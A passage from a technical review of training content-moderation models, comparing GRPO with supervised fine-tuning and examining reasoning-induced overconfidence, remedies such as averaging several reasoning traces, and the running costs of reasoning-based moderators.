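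On hateful memes, Mei and colleagues likewise found that plain GRPO scored below SFT. The SFT model had two advantages. It answered directly instead of explaining first, and its reported score was the best of several separately trained versions. Mei and colleagues also found that SFT on bare labels beat SFT on the model's own correct explanations, even when both models had to explain first at test time. Part of GRPO's deficit may therefore come from learning through explanations rather than from learning through rewards.

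The other moderation studies are less conclusive. Li and colleagues compare Hi-Guard with an SFT model, but the two also differ in prompt and architecture. In Piao and colleagues' test with changing policies, GRPO scored almost 13 points above SFT on the same data but still below the untrained model, so it may only have hurt performance less than SFT did.

### Fairer tests outside moderation

Researchers have made more careful comparisons on other tasks. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning by training Qwen3-4B-Base on arithmetic puzzles about ranges of numbers, each with one whole-number answer that a program can check. Both methods used the same problems and scoring program, with three runs of each. GRPO did better, and poorly chosen fine-tuning settings are unlikely to explain its lead, since Chaudhry tried nine settings for fine-tuning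 on each training set but only a single published recipe for GRPO.

| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Only those the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The untrained model scored 67.3 per cent. In the first two rows, each method also had 19,200 sampled answers. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, where its accuracy with the mixed training set was 58 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the untrained model.

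The model had little chance to learn those hard problems from fine-tuning, because the recipe kept every correct answer and most correct answers were to easy problems. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set were to hard problems. Refreshing the answers three times with the improving model recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points in the last row. Chaudhry therefore concludes only that GRPO beat this fine-tuning recipe, not filtered fine-tuning in general.

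His results also fit the idea that GRPO makes good answers more frequent. Accuracy on a single sampled answer rose from 42.5 per cent to between 70 and 77 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 96 to 98 per cent. But the untrained model already solved 98 per cent of the problems within 64 attempts, so this test could hardly have detected a new ability.

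In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on vision-language models that classified pictures or located objects in them. They suspected that GRPO does better because it ignores examples that the model always gets wrong. To test this, they removed those examples, about 13.5 per cent of the data, and ran ordinary SFT on the rest.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Familiar photographs (ImageNet) | Average of four unfamiliar test sets |
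|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 93.70% | 57.62% |
| GRPO | 90.80% | 59.48% |
| SFT without the hard examples | 91.44% | 62.10% |

Plain SFT did best on familiar pictures. GRPO beat it on unfamiliar ones, but SFT without the hard examples beat GRPO on both. GRPO also took 3.2 to 4.9 times as long as SFT without the hard examples, even counting the time needed to find those examples.

Chaudhry found no benefit from choosing problems by difficulty, but his result may still be consistent with this. Rejection sampling removes any problem that the model never solves, because there is no correct answer to train on, so the harmful examples may have been gone before he filtered anything.

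Removing hard examples from moderation training data has both benefits and drawbacks. Training only on hard examples raised the 7B model's accuracy on familiar photographs by 7 points but lowered it by 14 points on artistic versions of the same objects. In a moderation dataset, hard posts would include rare exceptions worth keeping as well as mislabeled posts that the platform should remove, so a person has to review them to tell them apart.

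None of these experiments tests the claim on content policies with all other conditions held equal. Still, the evidence gives a platform good reason to try GRPO if it has a few hundred careful labels and spare computing power. A platform that has many noisy labels and doesn't need written reasons has little reason to abandon SFT.

### Confidence scores near 0 and 1

A platform uses a model's confidence to decide what happens to a post. It might remove posts scored above 0.95 and send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human moderator. Models that reason before answering make this difficult because most of their scores are close to 0 or 1.

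Suppose a model flags 1,000 posts and 700 are violations. If nearly all 1,000 score above 0.99, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95 removes almost none of the 300 mistakes. The platform can then separate posts only by tiny differences in score, which may mean very little.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to recognise unsafe text prompts and answers, then tested it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy. But when they set the cut-off so that the model flagged no more than 1 per cent of safe texts, it caught 13.8 per cent of unsafe ones with reasoning and 40.0 per cent without. At that cut-off, if one text in a hundred were unsafe, about 12 per cent of the model's flags would be correct with reasoning and 29 per cent without.

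They also stopped the model partway through its reasoning to see how its confidence changed. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 per cent as the model reasoned. These models had gone through SFT or no extra training, so the crowding comes from reasoning before the decision and doesn't require reinforcement learning. This matters because moderators trained with GRPO usually reason before deciding.

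Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. One averages over several reasoning traces. If r is a trace and q is the prompt, the probability of a violation is

P(violation | q) = the average of P(violation | r, q) over traces r sampled from the model

If three of four traces for the post of a fifteen-year-old with a mocktail end in "violation", the average score is about 0.75, and the platform can send the post to a human reviewer. If all four traces for the bar post end in "violation", its average score stays near 1.

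On Meta's second task, averaging four traces raised recall at 90 per cent precision by 0.05 over a single trace generated with no randomness. Much of that gain may not come from averaging, because a single trace generated with the same randomness gained 0.03. Averaging eight traces also gained 0.03, and averaging 32 gained 0.05, so differences of 0.02 may be noise.

The other remedy is to have the model decide a second time, after short questions about the evidence. On the third task, this raised recall at 90 per cent precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision–recall curve rose less, from 0.77 to 0.89, but it is the steadier measure, because a handful of confident mistakes at the top of the ranking can reduce recall at 90 per cent precision almost to zero. The gain is still large for a few extra words per post, though Liu and colleagues report it for only one task.

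Chegini and colleagues instead averaged the scores with and without reasoning. They tested this on detecting unsupported answers, not on safety. On one set of questions about Covid-19, the average caught 79.2 per cent of unsupported answers at the 1 per cent limit, compared with 70.6 per cent with reasoning and 26.6 per cent without. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked badly, and on several safety datasets these scores caught nothing at that limit.

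### Running cost and delay

Reasoning also slows moderation of every post. A 250-word trace is roughly 330 tokens, while a decision alone needs only a few. Averaging four traces takes about 1,300 tokens, although the model can process the post and the policy once for all four.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a video moderator for TikTok that can either write an explanation or classify directly through an added output layer trained by SFT. TikTok uses the direct version in live service because it is faster. Earlier training on captions, questions about the guidelines and step-by-step reasoning still helped this version, raising precision at 90 per cent recall on unoriginal videos from 59.9 to 69.9 per cent. A platform can therefore get some benefit from reasoning during training without generating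 it for every post.

Several 2026 systems reason only when necessary. *AdaGuard* (2026), a filter for what users send to AI systems, trains one model with SFT and then GRPO to work with reasoning on, off or chosen automatically. *SingGuard* has a hybrid mode that first gives a safe-or-unsafe label and then reasons only if it is not confident. If one post in ten needed a 330-token reasoning trace, the average would fall to about 33 tokens plus the first label.

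The saving depends on the first label being uncertain for posts that need further reasoning. A boy with a beer bottle looks like an obvious violation, so a hybrid moderator might confidently flag the health ministry's poster and stop before considering the exception.
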